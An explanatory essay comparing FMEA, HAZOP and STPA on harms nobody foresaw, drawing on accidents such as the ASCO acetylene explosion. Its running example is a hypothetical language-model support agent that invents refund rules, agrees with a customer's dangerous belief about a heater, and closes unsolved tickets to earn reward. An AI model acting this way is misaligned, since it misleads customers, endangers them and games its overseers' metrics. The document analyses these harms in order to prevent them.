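# How hazard analysis methods handle harms that nobody foresaw

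## What hazard analysis is and what counts as an unforeseen harm

Hazard analysis is an organised search for the ways a system could cause harm, done before the system goes into use. Engineers do it for chemical plants, offshore platforms, aircraft and medical devices, and the law requires it in several of these industries. Usually a group of people who know the system work through its drawings by a set method. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they write down how each part could fail. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they look for deviations from what the designers intended. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they look for commands that would be unsafe in some context. All three methods produce a list of hazards, and the rest of the safety work starts from that list.

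Researchers have begun to try hazard analysis methods on AI systems, whose behaviour comes largely from training and only partly from a design document. They don't yet know how well a list of hazards written in advance can cover what such systems do, or how many of the recorded AI harms somebody could have listed beforehand. The answers depend a good deal on what "hazard" and "unforeseen" mean.

### Harm, hazard and hazardous situation

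ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the risk management standard known as ISO 14971, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. For AI systems, the definition needs to include damage to people's rights, because a program that wrongly denies a benefit claim may do so without injuring anyone or damaging anything. In the standard, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. Acetylene, a gas that burns at almost any concentration in air, is a hazard wherever someone stores it. Acetylene collecting in a closed shed, with a hot heater on the wall and people working outside, is a hazardous situation. The standard defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

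The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines "hazard" differently, as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. In its example of a nuclear power plant, the hazard is the release of radioactive material. The wind and the position of the nearest city help determine whether anyone dies, but they are not part of the hazard because the engineers control neither. The definition also excludes states that a system must be in to do its job, such as flight for an aircraft, even though an aircraft in flight can crash.

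By this definition, the hazard is the presence of acetylene in the shed rather than the acetylene itself, which makes STPA's "hazard" close to ISO's "hazardous situation". Leveson and Thomas also advise analysts to group their system-level hazards if they have more than about seven to ten. Two teams can therefore list very different numbers of hazards for the same plant without disagreeing about anything, so counting hazards is a poor way to compare their work.

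### Why a missing hazard escapes every later step

Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer lists the hazards, estimates the risk from each, decides whether that risk is acceptable, and adds controls where it is not. The steps after hazard identification cover only the hazards on the list. If a hazard is missing, nobody estimates its probability, pays for a safeguard against it or writes a test for it. The omission is also hard to notice, because an incomplete list looks just like a complete one.

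Australia's offshore petroleum safety regulator, NOPSEMA, warns operators in *Hazard identification* (2022) that an old study listing no hazards for some part of a platform is no evidence that there are none. The earlier team may have done poor work or screened out a hazard on a wrong assumption, or the facility may have changed since. NOPSEMA also tells operators to use accident records as a check but not to rely on them alone, because a recorded incident is one example out of a vast range of possible ones, most of which will never happen.

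An explosion in New Jersey shows the whole sequence. The Acetylene Services Company (ASCO) made acetylene in Perth Amboy by mixing calcium carbide with water, and it recycled some of the water through pipes in a wooden shed. In winter the workers left a drain valve in the shed open overnight to keep the line from freezing. Only a check valve, meant to let water through in one direction, separated the gas in the generator from the open drain. On 25 January 2005 gas flowed backwards past the check valve, filled the shed and exploded, killing three workers.

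The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *Explosion at ASCO* (2006) found that the company's 1996 hazard analysis did not identify the danger of having that drain in the shed, and that the company never made the update that regulations required in 2001. The shed had no ventilation, and its heater ran at about 1,100°F, well above the 580°F at which acetylene can ignite by itself. Neither the check valve nor the block valve on the line was on any inspection schedule, and the operating manual did not mention the recycled water. Identifying the danger in 1996 might not have corrected all of these problems, since the company also skipped its update and kept poor training records. But because the analysis left it out, nobody had a documented reason to treat the shed as a place where acetylene could be present.

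### Two senses of "emergent"

Safety engineers and AI researchers both talk about emergent behaviour, and they mean different things by it.

For engineers, an emergent property is one that arises from the way parts interact and that no part has by itself. Leveson and Thomas describe a day when the car ferries in Washington state came to a standstill. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Parked cars on a ferry do exactly that, so the rental cars were disabled and tow trucks had to drag them ashore, even though no part had failed. An emergent property need not be a surprise. Leveson and Thomas count the safety of a national airspace as one, and air traffic control exists to produce it.

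The other sense of "emergent" is used in machine learning. The developers of a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, choose the data and the training objective but do not write the individual behaviours. When the trained model does something they neither specified nor expected, researchers call that emergent too. This sense depends on what the developers expected, not on interacting parts, so a single model tested alone can show it. A behaviour also becomes less emergent in this sense once one laboratory has published it, because other laboratories then have more reason to expect it. The phrase "emergent model behaviour" distinguishes this sense from the first.

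### Foreseen and foreseeable

A harm was foreseen if somebody wrote it into the analysis before it happened. It was foreseeable if somebody could have done so with what was known at the time. Anyone with the document can check whether a harm was foreseen, but whether it was foreseeable is a judgement, and people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about it.

A hazard analysis can miss many hazards that are already known. In *Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects*, Carter and Smith (2006) examined method statements, the documents that set out how a crew will do a job safely, from three British building projects. They compared the hazards listed in the statements with those that should have been listed, given current knowledge. At best, the statements identified 89.9% of those hazards on a nuclear project, 72.8% on a railway project and 66.5% on a project that mixed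 railway and general construction. No more than 6.7% of the statements identified all the hazards they should have. These percentages cover only known hazards, and the study could not measure how many unknown ones there were.

Sometimes a harm goes unforeseen even though people in the same company have the knowledge needed to predict it. In August 2012 a pipe burst at an oil refinery and released a cloud of flammable vapour over nineteen employees. Sulphidation corrosion had eaten away about 90% of the pipe wall near the break. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Key lessons from incidents* (2021) records that the company's technical staff knew this kind of corrosion well. The year before, inspectors had found it in a neighbouring pipe made of the same steel and carrying the same fluid, and the company had replaced much of that pipe. Nobody in charge of the work considered that the pipe that later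 burst might be just as thin.

It helps to distinguish three levels of foreseeability in cases like these. A harm is foreseeable in kind if people knew that this type of harm could happen. It is foreseeable in mechanism if they also knew how it could be caused, and in the particular case if they also had reason to expect it of this system in this use. The refinery fire was foreseeable at all three levels. The ASCO explosion probably was too, since a worker had already seen the check valve leak and the drain was routinely left open. However, these judgments were made after the events, and hindsight bias makes any event look more predictable.

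Whether a harm counts as unforeseen also depends on how broadly it is described. The 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico was foreseeable as a blowout, the uncontrolled escape of oil and gas from a well. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017) points out that a blowout is an obvious entry for any offshore risk analysis. But in this case the crew misjudged the results of a pressure test and missed signs in the log data that fluid was entering the well. Then the diverter could not divert the gas, and the ram that should have cut and sealed the well failed. The association thinks this combination was probably not a relevant scenario for anyone before the accident, so the disaster was unforeseen if the analysis had to name the combination.

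How broadly entries are worded affects any figure on coverage, the share of actual incidents whose type a prior hazard analysis had listed. An analyst can push coverage towards 100% by writing vague entries, or towards zero by counting an incident as listed only if an entry describes its full sequence of events. A fair test of whether an entry is too broad is whether an engineer could have worked out from it what to change. The entry "blowout" is reason enough to fit a blowout preventer, but an engineer reading it would be unlikely to plan for a misread pressure test followed by a ram that does not seal.

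### When the knowledge did not exist

Some harms cannot be foreseen at all because nobody yet has the knowledge to predict them. Until about 1960, engineers accepted that natural gas could not explode in the open air, based partly on experiments that had used too little gas. Later trials with larger volumes showed that all hydrocarbon gases can explode in the open air, as the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association recounts. A competent hazard analysis from 1955 could therefore have wrongly left out such explosions.

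*Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) calls accidents of this type "epistemic accidents", meaning that engineers acted on logical, well-founded beliefs that turned out to be false. Downer's example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an eighteen-foot strip of its fuselage at 24,000 feet in 1988. The aviation community believed that fatigue cracks grew slowly enough for routine inspections to catch them, and that if the skin did tear, straps around each small panel would confine the damage. Both beliefs proved false on that flight. Downer expects such accidents more often in highly innovative systems. The gas explosions are a clearer example, since Flight 243 is open to dispute. The official investigators also faulted the airline's maintenance, while the airline replied that it had complied with every relevant rule.

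Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, distinguishes three kinds of surprise: events unknown to everyone, events known to somebody but not to the analysts, and events the analysts considered but dismissed as too improbable to matter. Haugen and Vinnem (2015), in *Perspectives on risk and the unforeseen*, object to calling all of these "black swans". They would keep the term for events that nobody knew of, because they think the wider use leads to bad risk management. They have a point, since an accident that some specialist could have predicted calls for a different remedy from one that nobody could. Hazards that analysts list and then dismiss complicate measures of coverage, because they count as foreseen and raise the figure, yet may have had no more protection than if nobody had thought of them.

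### The example: a customer-service agent

The running example is an imaginary online shop with a customer-service agent built on a language model. The agent answers questions about products and orders, can issue small refunds without asking a human, and earns a reward for every ticket it closes. We will use three harms to test what a hazard analysis would have caught.

The first is that the agent invents a refund policy. Something close to this happened in November 2022, when a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a man whose grandmother had just died that he could claim a reduced fare after buying his ticket. The airline's actual policy did not allow claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a Canadian small-claims tribunal, ordered the airline to pay him $812.02, including interest and fees. The airline did not disclose what sort of chatbot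 it was, so the case shows that this kind of harm can happen but not what mechanism caused it.

A later case shows the mechanism. In April 2025, users of the coding tool Cursor were logged out and wrote to customer support. An AI bot named Sam replied that this was expected under a new login policy, which the bot had made up, as Fortune reported. Customers cancelled their subscriptions, according to *Incident 1039* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI. Anyone who builds a support agent in 2026 can foresee this kind of harm and its mechanism. If the agent has no current copy of the refund rules, the builder can also foresee the harm in that particular case.

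In the second test harm, the agent agrees with a customer's dangerous false belief. A customer writes that the heater they bought is of course safe to leave running under a blanket, and the agent says yes. Most analysts would think to list "gives wrong safety information", which covers the kind of harm but doesn't identify the narrower mechanism, in which the agent gives way to what the customer already believes. A tester with only that broad entry might ask neutral questions about heaters, get correct answers and pass the agent.

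The third is that the agent closes tickets without solving them. It might mark a complaint as resolved because the customer took a day to reply. The customer never gets the refund, and the shop's figures improve. The model, the ticket software and the reward all work as designed, so the harm is emergent in the safety engineer's sense. Whether it is also an emergent model behaviour depends on what the developers expected. A manager who had paid human staff per closed ticket would probably have foreseen it.

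## What FMEA and HAZOP can and cannot find: failures and deviations

An FMEA team looks for failures, and a HAZOP team looks for deviations. Neither team needs a record of past accidents, so either can list a harm that has never happened. But both need a description of the system and somebody who can imagine what could go wrong.

*PHAs* (Miller and Lakhani, 2025), an article on process hazard analysis in the chemical industry, traces FMEA to MIL-P-1629, a US military procedure of 1949. *75 Years of FMEAs* (Barsalou, 2024) uses the same date but reports that other authors give different years and credit different organisations. HAZOP began at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in 1963, or in 1964 according to *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (Crawley, 2018). Ken Gee, a production manager there, took a technique that ICI used for questioning management decisions and applied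 it to the design of a phenol plant. Three people met three days a week for four months (*Safety first*, SCI, 2016). *Trevor Kletz* (Flavell-While), a profile of the ICI safety adviser who later promoted the method, reports that they found many hazards and operating problems that nobody would have foreseen otherwise. The claim that nobody would have foreseen them otherwise is an advocate's judgement, since nobody designed the plant a second time without the study.

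### FMEA step by step

The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), a later military standard, sets out the steps. The team first defines what each item in the system does, in which phase of operation and in what surroundings. It draws block diagrams of how the items depend on one another. For each item, it then lists the failure modes and their probable causes, and traces the effects of each mode on the item, the next larger assembly and the whole system. Finally, the team grades the severity of the worst outcome, records how an operator would notice the failure, and proposes a design change.

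The team lists failure modes by working through seven prompts. Six cover whether an item could start too early, fail to start on time, work intermittently, fail to stop, lose its output or deliver degraded output. The seventh covers "other unique failure conditions". The department requires the team to describe all "predictable" failure modes but does not specify who must be able to predict them.

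One failure mode of the check valve at the Acetylene Services Company, for example, is to leak backwards. The effect on the valve's own line is that acetylene enters the recycled-water pipe. The next effect is that gas reaches the drain in the shed, and the final effect is an explosion. But the analyst would find the last two effects only by knowing that workers left the drain open on winter nights. The open drain was normal practice, not a failure of any item, so it would have had no row of its own. The analyst would have had to learn of it from somebody who worked there.

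A team can list physical items, or it can list functions and consider how each output could go wrong. Only the second approach suits the customer-service agent, because nobody can break a language model down into parts with separate, known jobs. The department excluded software from its standard.

### The risk priority number

A finished worksheet may have hundreds of rows, and the team has to decide which to deal with first. In the version of FMEA that the car industry made popular, the team scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D). A 10 for detection means that the team is very unlikely to catch the failure before it does harm. Multiplying the scores gives the risk priority number, or RPN:

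RPN = S × O × D

The risk priority number (RPN) lies between 1 and 1,000, but Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi (2019), in *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers*, calculated that 88% of the numbers in that range can never occur. The three highest possible scores are 1,000, 900 and 810. Lower down the scale, many combinations of ratings can give the same score. For example, 24 different combinations give an RPN of 60.

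Very different risks can therefore have the same RPN. A failure that kills people but is rare and fairly easy to detect might score 10 × 2 × 3 = 60, and one that mildly annoys customers every day might score 2 × 10 × 3 = 60. If the team decides that the annoyance is slightly harder to detect and raises its detection score from 3 to 4, its RPN rises to 80, above that of the fatal failure. The effect of a single point also depends on the other two scores. One more point of severity adds 64 to the RPN when occurrence and detection are both 8, but only 4 when they are both 2.

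The scores are ranks, so a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, points out that this makes multiplying the scores mathematically invalid. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) calls the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective". Attempts to fix the formula tend to create new faults. Adding the three scores, for instance, closes the gaps between possible results, but as many as 75 combinations then share one total. Ciani and colleagues compared several such formulas and concluded that the original is still suitable in many real cases. That seems too generous for safety work, because a low detection score can give a potentially fatal failure a low priority. In 2019 the American and German car industries' joint FMEA handbook replaced the product with an "action priority" that gives severity the most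 weight.

No formula for combining scores can account for a failure mode that nobody listed, because that failure mode has no scores. The results only rank the failure modes the team thought of, but after an afternoon of arguing over whether one deserves 60 or 72, the team can feel that it has measured the risk of the system.

### HAZOP step by step

BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001), the British edition of the international standard IEC 61882, describes the HAZOP procedure. A 2016 edition replaced it, but Primatech, a process-safety firm, concluded that its new terms should not change how process-safety teams work.

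The team usually has four to seven members, including the designer, somebody who will use the system, and a leader with no stake in the design. They divide the system into parts small enough that they can state the purpose of each. Process engineers call these parts nodes, and a node may be a pipe, a vessel or one step of a procedure. For each node, the team writes down the design intention, which is what the designers want to happen there. The members then pick a parameter, such as flow or temperature, and combine it with a guide word to get a deviation, a formula given in Haugen and Rausand's lecture slides, *Risk Assessment*. For example, NO and "flow" give "no flow", and MORE and "temperature" give "higher temperature".

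If the deviation is credible, the team works backwards to its causes and forwards to its consequences. It notes existing safeguards, agrees on any action, and moves on to the next combination. The basic guide words are NO, MORE, LESS, AS WELL AS, PART OF, REVERSE and OTHER THAN. EARLY, LATE, BEFORE and AFTER cover timing and sequence.

At the acetylene plant, combining the guide word REVERSE with "flow" would have pointed a team towards gas running back up the water line. *Experimental methods in chemical engineering*, by Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues, gives a defective check valve as a typical cause of reverse flow. The team would still have needed to know about the shed and its open drain, because a HAZOP covers only the parts and activities shown in the drawings and documents the team has.

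HAZOP can't start without a stated design intention, since BSI defines a deviation as a departure from that intention. BSI notes that written intentions tend to cover basic functions under normal conditions, but rarely mention severe vibration or voltage surges and leave out wear and corrosion. The team has to add these from its own knowledge.

The results therefore depend heavily on who takes part. ICI developed HAZOP partly to reduce this dependence. According to *HAZOP*, UK Ministry of Defence guidance on ASEMS Online, the company thought the quality of its earlier reviews depended too heavily on the people in the team. The guide words helped, but BSI still lists the leader's ability and the members' knowledge among the method's limitations. *HAZOP failure* (Feltoe, 2013) describes HAZOP as a way of extracting information from people who have it, which means the knowledge isn't available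 if the project picks the wrong people. In Feltoe's experience, HAZOPs also commonly have too little time or start from a design that nobody has properly reviewed.

Crawley describes an accident that shows how much a HAZOP depends on what the team knows. Two water tanks on an offshore platform shared a vent pipe, and one of them collapsed. Investigators tried several explanations without success, then ran a HAZOP on the drawings. At one guide word, a team member slowly worked out that the slope of the vent line, which the drawings showed, could trap water. The water would block the vent, and a vacuum could then form in the tank. Crawley, who helped write the industry's guide to HAZOP, thinks a study before the accident would probably not have found this problem. An earlier team would have had the same drawings and guide words, but the investigators also knew that a tank had collapsed and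 kept looking until they could explain it.

### An FMEA of the customer-service agent

A short FMEA of the online shop's agent might have these four rows. The scores are illustrative.

| Step | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the refund rule | Finds no current rule | Agent makes one up and the customer relies on it | Policy file missing or out of date | 5 | 4 | 6 | 120 |
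| Answer a safety question | Gives a wrong answer | Burn or house fire | Agent lacks the maker's instructions | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
| Issue a refund | Pays twice | Shop loses money | Payment system times out and the agent tries again | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Close the ticket | Closes it too early | Customer never gets the refund | Customer is slow to reply | 4 | 5 | 3 | 60 |

The prompt about lost output leads to the first row and so to the invented refund policy. But the team will record that effect only if it already knows that a language model that has no rule to follow may invent a plausible one. A team used to ordinary databases would expect an error message, give the row a severity of 2 and move on to the next row.

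The heater case falls under degraded output, but the row lists the wrong cause, since the agent may have the maker's instructions and still defer to the customer's belief. The team gave this row a detection score of 3 because it plans to test the agent with neutral questions about heaters. The agent would pass those tests, so 9 might be a better score. That would raise the RPN from 60 to 180 and move the row to the top of the sheet. Missing a cause can therefore distort the score of a listed failure mode.

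Early closing is the easiest to find, because "starts too early" is the first prompt. But if the team blames slow customers, it will only lengthen the waiting time, and the agent will still earn a reward for every ticket it closes, solved or not. The reward works as the shop designed it, so it doesn't appear on the sheet as a failure.

### A HAZOP of the same agent

For the HAZOP, the team first has to write down what the agent should do.

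| Intention | Guide word | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard or action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the shop's refund rule | OTHER THAN | States a rule the shop does not have | No matching passage in the policy file | Customer relies on it and the shop pays | Copy the rule word for word or pass the customer to a human |
| Give the maker's safety instructions | REVERSE | Calls a dangerous use safe | Agent goes along with the customer's belief | Burn or house fire | Show the maker's warning with every safety answer |
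| Close the ticket once the problem is solved | BEFORE | Closes it while the problem remains | Shop rewards closed tickets | Customer never gets the refund | Ask the customer to confirm |

The first row needs the same knowledge as in the FMEA: that the model may fill a gap with an invention.

In the second row, applying REVERSE gives an answer that is the opposite of the right one, which is closer to the heater case than a general "wrong answer". BSI's table of interpretations for programmable electronic systems marks REVERSE as "normally not relevant", which makes sense for control signals. A team that copied the table for its chatbot would have dropped the most useful guide word for this harm. Even with REVERSE on the list, the team needs somebody who has seen a model agree with a mistaken user to identify the cause. Without that person, the team would probably write "agent lacks the instructions",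 as it did in the FMEA.

Whether HAZOP finds the harm in the third row depends on how the shop's design document words the intention. If the document says the agent closes a ticket "once the problem is solved", closing it sooner is a deviation, and the guide word BEFORE leads straight to it. If the document says the agent closes any ticket after 24 hours without a reply, the agent is doing what the designers intended, so there is no deviation to find, even though the customer loses the refund in both cases.

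### Whether OTHER THAN covers everything

BSI defines the guide word OTHER THAN as "complete substitution", which seems to cover any surprise. Emergent model behaviour falls under OTHER THAN if the agent does it instead of its job, and under AS WELL AS if the agent does it in addition to its job. A team could apply both guide words to every intention and claim to have covered all possible emergent behaviour before the agent serves any customers.

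An engineer could not work out what to prevent, or how, from the resulting entry. "Agent does something other than answer the question" covers both giving away another customer's address and replying in Portuguese. BSI warns study leaders that a guide word that is too specific limits discussion, and one that is too general may fail to focus the study.

The guide word OTHER THAN works better for a chemical plant than for a language model because the plant has fewer alternatives to consider. Applied to the material in a pipe, it means that the wrong material is flowing, and the team can go through the substances on the site that could get into that pipe. A language model can produce any text, though the team can narrow the search by applying the guide word to smaller details. Applied to "the number of days allowed for a refund", it gives "wrong number of days", which a programmer can check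 against the policy file. But somebody has to choose which details to examine, and nobody would choose "the customer's existing beliefs" without some reason to think they affect the answer.

BSI has the team define what each combination of guide word and element means for the system being studied. The team uses these definitions to direct its search, so they measure a study's coverage better than the guide words do.

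New guide words can help here. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes a 90-minute exercise in which people search for unrecorded objections, without automated help, using the guide words NO, PARTIAL, WRONG LEVEL, DEFERRED, ASSUMED and AS-IF. In the heater case, a team that applied ASSUMED to the safety answer might consider what the agent takes for granted from the customer's message, and so find the false belief. However, this is easy to see once the harm is known, and a fair test would check whether teams find such harms without knowing them beforehand.

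### Limits that come from the methods themselves

FMEA begins with a failure, so it has trouble finding harm that occurs when nothing fails, especially if the team lists physical items. On the Washington ferries, the anti-theft devices disabled the rental cars as designed, which no list of broken components would have included. A team that listed functions could have written "disables the car when nobody is stealing it", provided that somebody had thought about ferries. To find such harms, the team needs to know where people will use the product.

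Interactions are harder to find because both methods examine failures or parts one at a time. The Department of Defense has FMEA teams treat each failure as the only one in the system. It makes exceptions for undetectable failures and for combinations that could be catastrophic, but it cannot require teams to analyze every combination. A system with 200 failure modes has 19,900 possible pairs and more than 1.3 million possible groups of three. BSI likewise says that HAZOP considers parts individually. For serious interactions, it recommends fault trees, which show how several causes combine, and event trees, which show how one event leads to others. A HAZOP team can trace a deviation from one part to the next, but BSI says that teams often don't do this.

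Miller and Lakhani describe teams' habit of dismissing severe scenarios as "double jeopardy", meaning that two or more independent things would have to go wrong at once. They point out that past catastrophes rarely came from a single initiating event. STPA approaches interactions differently, starting from the commands that pass between parts.

For AI systems, the most serious limit is missing specifications. The shop wanted an agent that answers questions about products and orders, but the same model will respond if a customer asks whether two cleaning products are safe to mix. No document describes what should happen then, so a HAZOP team has no intention to apply a guide word to. The heater case has the same gap, because the shop never decided how the agent should treat a customer who is sure of something false. If the shop had written "the agent corrects mistaken beliefs about safety",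 the harm would have been an ordinary deviation, and the team would have found it even with the guide word NO. But somebody would have had to see the danger first to write that sentence.

Mocellin and colleagues describe a similar problem in research laboratories, where HAZOP may work less well because people lack established knowledge of the process and cannot be certain what an experiment will do. They also warn that HAZOP's formal structure gives practitioners a false sense that the analysis is comprehensive. A shop building on a language model is in a similar position to these laboratories, although it can learn from others who have used similar models.

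### What defenders of the methods reply

Engineers who use FMEA and HAZOP can fairly object that much of this criticism treats the standard forms as fixed. The Department of Defense expects teams to tailor the analysis to each project. BSI interprets guide words for data and control signals, and lets teams add others if they choose them before the study begins. Mocellin and colleagues list variants of HAZOP for human error, written procedures, software, control computers and cyber threats. Crawley maintains that the method is limited only by its users' imagination and creativity, and gives the example of a team that applied it to a written operating procedure and found that the procedure itself was dangerous.

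This reply succeeds for the ticket harm. A team that studied the shop's whole procedure for handling complaints, not just the software, would come to the step where the shop rewards the agent. If the intention there is to reward solved problems, the guide word OTHER THAN leads almost at once to "rewards closed tickets". Software guide words are enough to find the invented refund policy if somebody on the team knows how language models behave. The heater case is more difficult. Extra rows and guide words give the team more chances to think of it, but somebody still has to realize that a customer's belief can change the answer, so imagination is a considerable limit even if it is the only one.

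A team can also make an accident less likely without foreseeing all of it. Crawley recounts that in 1984 a HAZOP team for the Clyde oil platform found that a rush of gas could blow out the liquid seal in the degasser, which removes gas from drilling mud. The team also found that the planned two-way diverter was unreliable and that its bends would erode. The designers deepened the seal and fitted a single diverter. In 2010, Deepwater Horizon had a two-way diverter similar to the rejected design and an off-the-shelf degasser whose seal blew. Crawley believes that the two Clyde changes could have reduced the damage. The Clyde team had found these two weak points by studying single deviations, without predicting the sequence of events in the Gulf of Mexico.

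*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025), a position paper on products that use machine learning, says that developers rarely adopt FMEA or STPA because traditional hazard analysis is time-consuming and depends on highly experienced experts. The phenol study took three people about fifty days each. A small company is unlikely to spend that much time on a chatbot, let alone repeat the analysis whenever the supplier changes the model. When such a product causes harm, the hazard may have gone unforeseen because nobody applied a method at all.

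For the most severe outcomes, Miller and Lakhani advise teams to assume that the outcome has happened, even if nobody can name a cause, and then consider how to detect it and limit the damage. Their example is a compressor that vibrates until it leaks. A team that can't explain the vibration can still fit vibration sensors and gas detectors. The shop's team could start from "a customer is burned after following the agent's advice" and decide that every answer about heaters must carry the maker's printed warning. The warning would appear whether the agent had lacked the instructions or had given way to the customer, so the team would not need to know the mechanism, though it would still need to have thought of burns.

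## What STPA can and cannot find: unsafe control

An STPA team decides which losses it wants to prevent, then searches the system for commands that could cause them. It doesn't need a list of parts that might break. The method is based on a theory of accidents that Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sets out in *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012).

### Accidents as failures of control

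Leveson's theory, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. A system is safe as long as its behaviour is kept within certain limits, which Leveson calls safety constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. The controllers that enforce these constraints may be computers, pilots, managers or regulators. An accident happens when they fail to enforce a constraint, even if no part has broken.

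Broken parts still matter in this theory. *An STPA Primer* (2013) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, where a rubber seal failed. The larger problem was that this left the propellant gas uncontrolled.

According to the primer, the barriers that engineers add to prevent accidents are often less independent than they look. This is its objection to older theories, which describe an accident as a chain of failures that barriers can break. At the chemical plant in Bhopal, the scrubber, flare tower, water spouts, refrigeration and alarms all failed to work. This combination would have been extremely unlikely if each had failed by chance. But the company had cut maintenance and turned off the refrigeration because of financial pressure, so the failures had a common cause. Auditors had noted many of the problems two years earlier.

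### When the process model is wrong

A controller needs a model of the thing it controls in order to choose commands. Leveson calls this a process model. A thermostat's process model holds little more than the current temperature and the target, while an air traffic controller's is far more complex. Leveson and Thomas call the contents of a process model "beliefs", even when the controller is a computer. Feedback keeps the model up to date. If the model is wrong, the controller can cause an accident even when it follows its rules perfectly.

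This happened to the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown. The legs vibrated as they unfolded during the descent, and their sensors briefly signalled a landing. The software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground. According to Leveson and Thomas, engineers had started the software early to even out the load on the processor. The vibration was within the design limits, and the software did what its specification required. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) adds that the safety assessment relied on fault trees and a form of FMEA, and did not reveal the missing requirement.

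People have process models too. In 2012 a Tupolev airliner touched down so softly in Moscow that the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. The software's model therefore still had the aircraft in the air, and the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, would not deploy. The pilots' model was also wrong, because they assumed the reversers would deploy as usual. They increased engine power to stop faster, which instead drove the aircraft forwards until it hit a highway embankment.

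### Losses, hazards and the control structure

In the first step of STPA, the team lists the losses that stakeholders would not accept. These can involve anything stakeholders value, such as lives, vehicles, private information or reputation. The team then lists the hazards that could lead to these losses and inverts each one to get a constraint. For example, "aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground" becomes "aircraft must keep a safe distance from other objects on the ground".

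In the second step, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Controllers with more authority go higher up. Downward arrows are commands, and upward arrows are feedback. In Leveson and Thomas's main example, the flight crew is above a brake computer, which is above the wheel brakes. The computer has to pulse the brakes if the aircraft skids, so it needs feedback on wheel speed to detect a skid.

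The diagram can already reveal flaws, such as a controller that lacks the feedback it needs or two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same machine. An arrow represents a command, but does not mean that anyone obeys it. Pilots, for example, sometimes have good reason to disregard air traffic control. The team considers such cases later.

### Four questions for every command

In the third step, the team takes each command in the diagram and considers whether it could lead to a hazard in any of four ways:

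1. The controller does not give the command.
2. The controller gives the command.
3. The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The controller stops it too soon or continues it for too long.

Each "yes" is an unsafe control action, and the team must state the context that makes it unsafe. Braking is necessary on landing, but "the brake computer applies the brakes during a normal takeoff" is an unsafe control action. The team records it even if the crew could probably switch off the computer in time, because STPA is a worst-case analysis.

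Leveson and Thomas call these four categories "provably complete". They are complete in a narrow sense, because a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a command it gives has a start and sometimes a duration. But everything that could be wrong with the content of a command falls into the second category. For brakes, the team can consider too little force, too much force and force on the wrong side. A language model's output may be a paragraph of text, which has no such scale, so the category becomes about as broad as HAZOP's OTHER THAN.

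The team also has to find the contexts in which a control action is dangerous. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) makes this search more systematic by splitting the context into variables and putting combinations of their values in a table. Three yes-or-no variables give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 contexts, and ten give 1,024. The table can cover every combination of the chosen variables, but it omits any variable that nobody thought of.

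### Loss scenarios

In the fourth step, the team writes loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could come about. It also looks for ways in which a correct command might not take effect. Thomas's 2025 slides divide the scenarios into four classes by where the trouble lies:

- The controller receives correct information but still gives an unsafe command.
- The information is wrong or missing.
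- The command changes or gets lost on the way.
- The controlled process does not respond to the command as it should.

For example, the brake computer might fail to brake after landing. This could happen if the anti-skid function makes the measured wheel speed drop to zero for a moment, so the computer's process model shows the aircraft has stopped. An engineer can act on this scenario, for instance by having the computer ignore very short zero readings.

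### An STPA of the customer-service agent

Suppose the online shop's team lists three losses: a customer suffers injury or property damage, a customer loses money the shop owes them, and the shop loses money. It then lists three hazards:

- **H1:** A customer has advice from the shop that contradicts the maker's safety instructions.
- **H2:** A customer relies on terms that the shop does not offer.
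- **H3:** A complaint is unsolved and nobody is working on it.

In the control structure, the agent is above the ticket software, the payment system and the customer. It closes tickets, issues refunds and sends answers. It receives ticket status, payment confirmations and customers' replies as feedback. The shop's managers are above the agent. They write its instructions and set its reward, and they receive a weekly count of closed tickets.

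The four questions lead to these unsafe control actions, among others:

| Controller | Unsafe control action | Question | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | States a refund rule when the shop has no such rule | 2 | H2 |
| Agent | Tells a customer that a use is safe when the maker warns against it | 2 | H1 |
| Agent | Closes a ticket before the problem is solved | 3 | H3 |
| Managers | Reward the agent for a closed ticket when the problem remains | 2 | H3 |

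The managers' reward, which was missing from the FMEA, is in this table because the managers are controllers and the reward is one of their commands.

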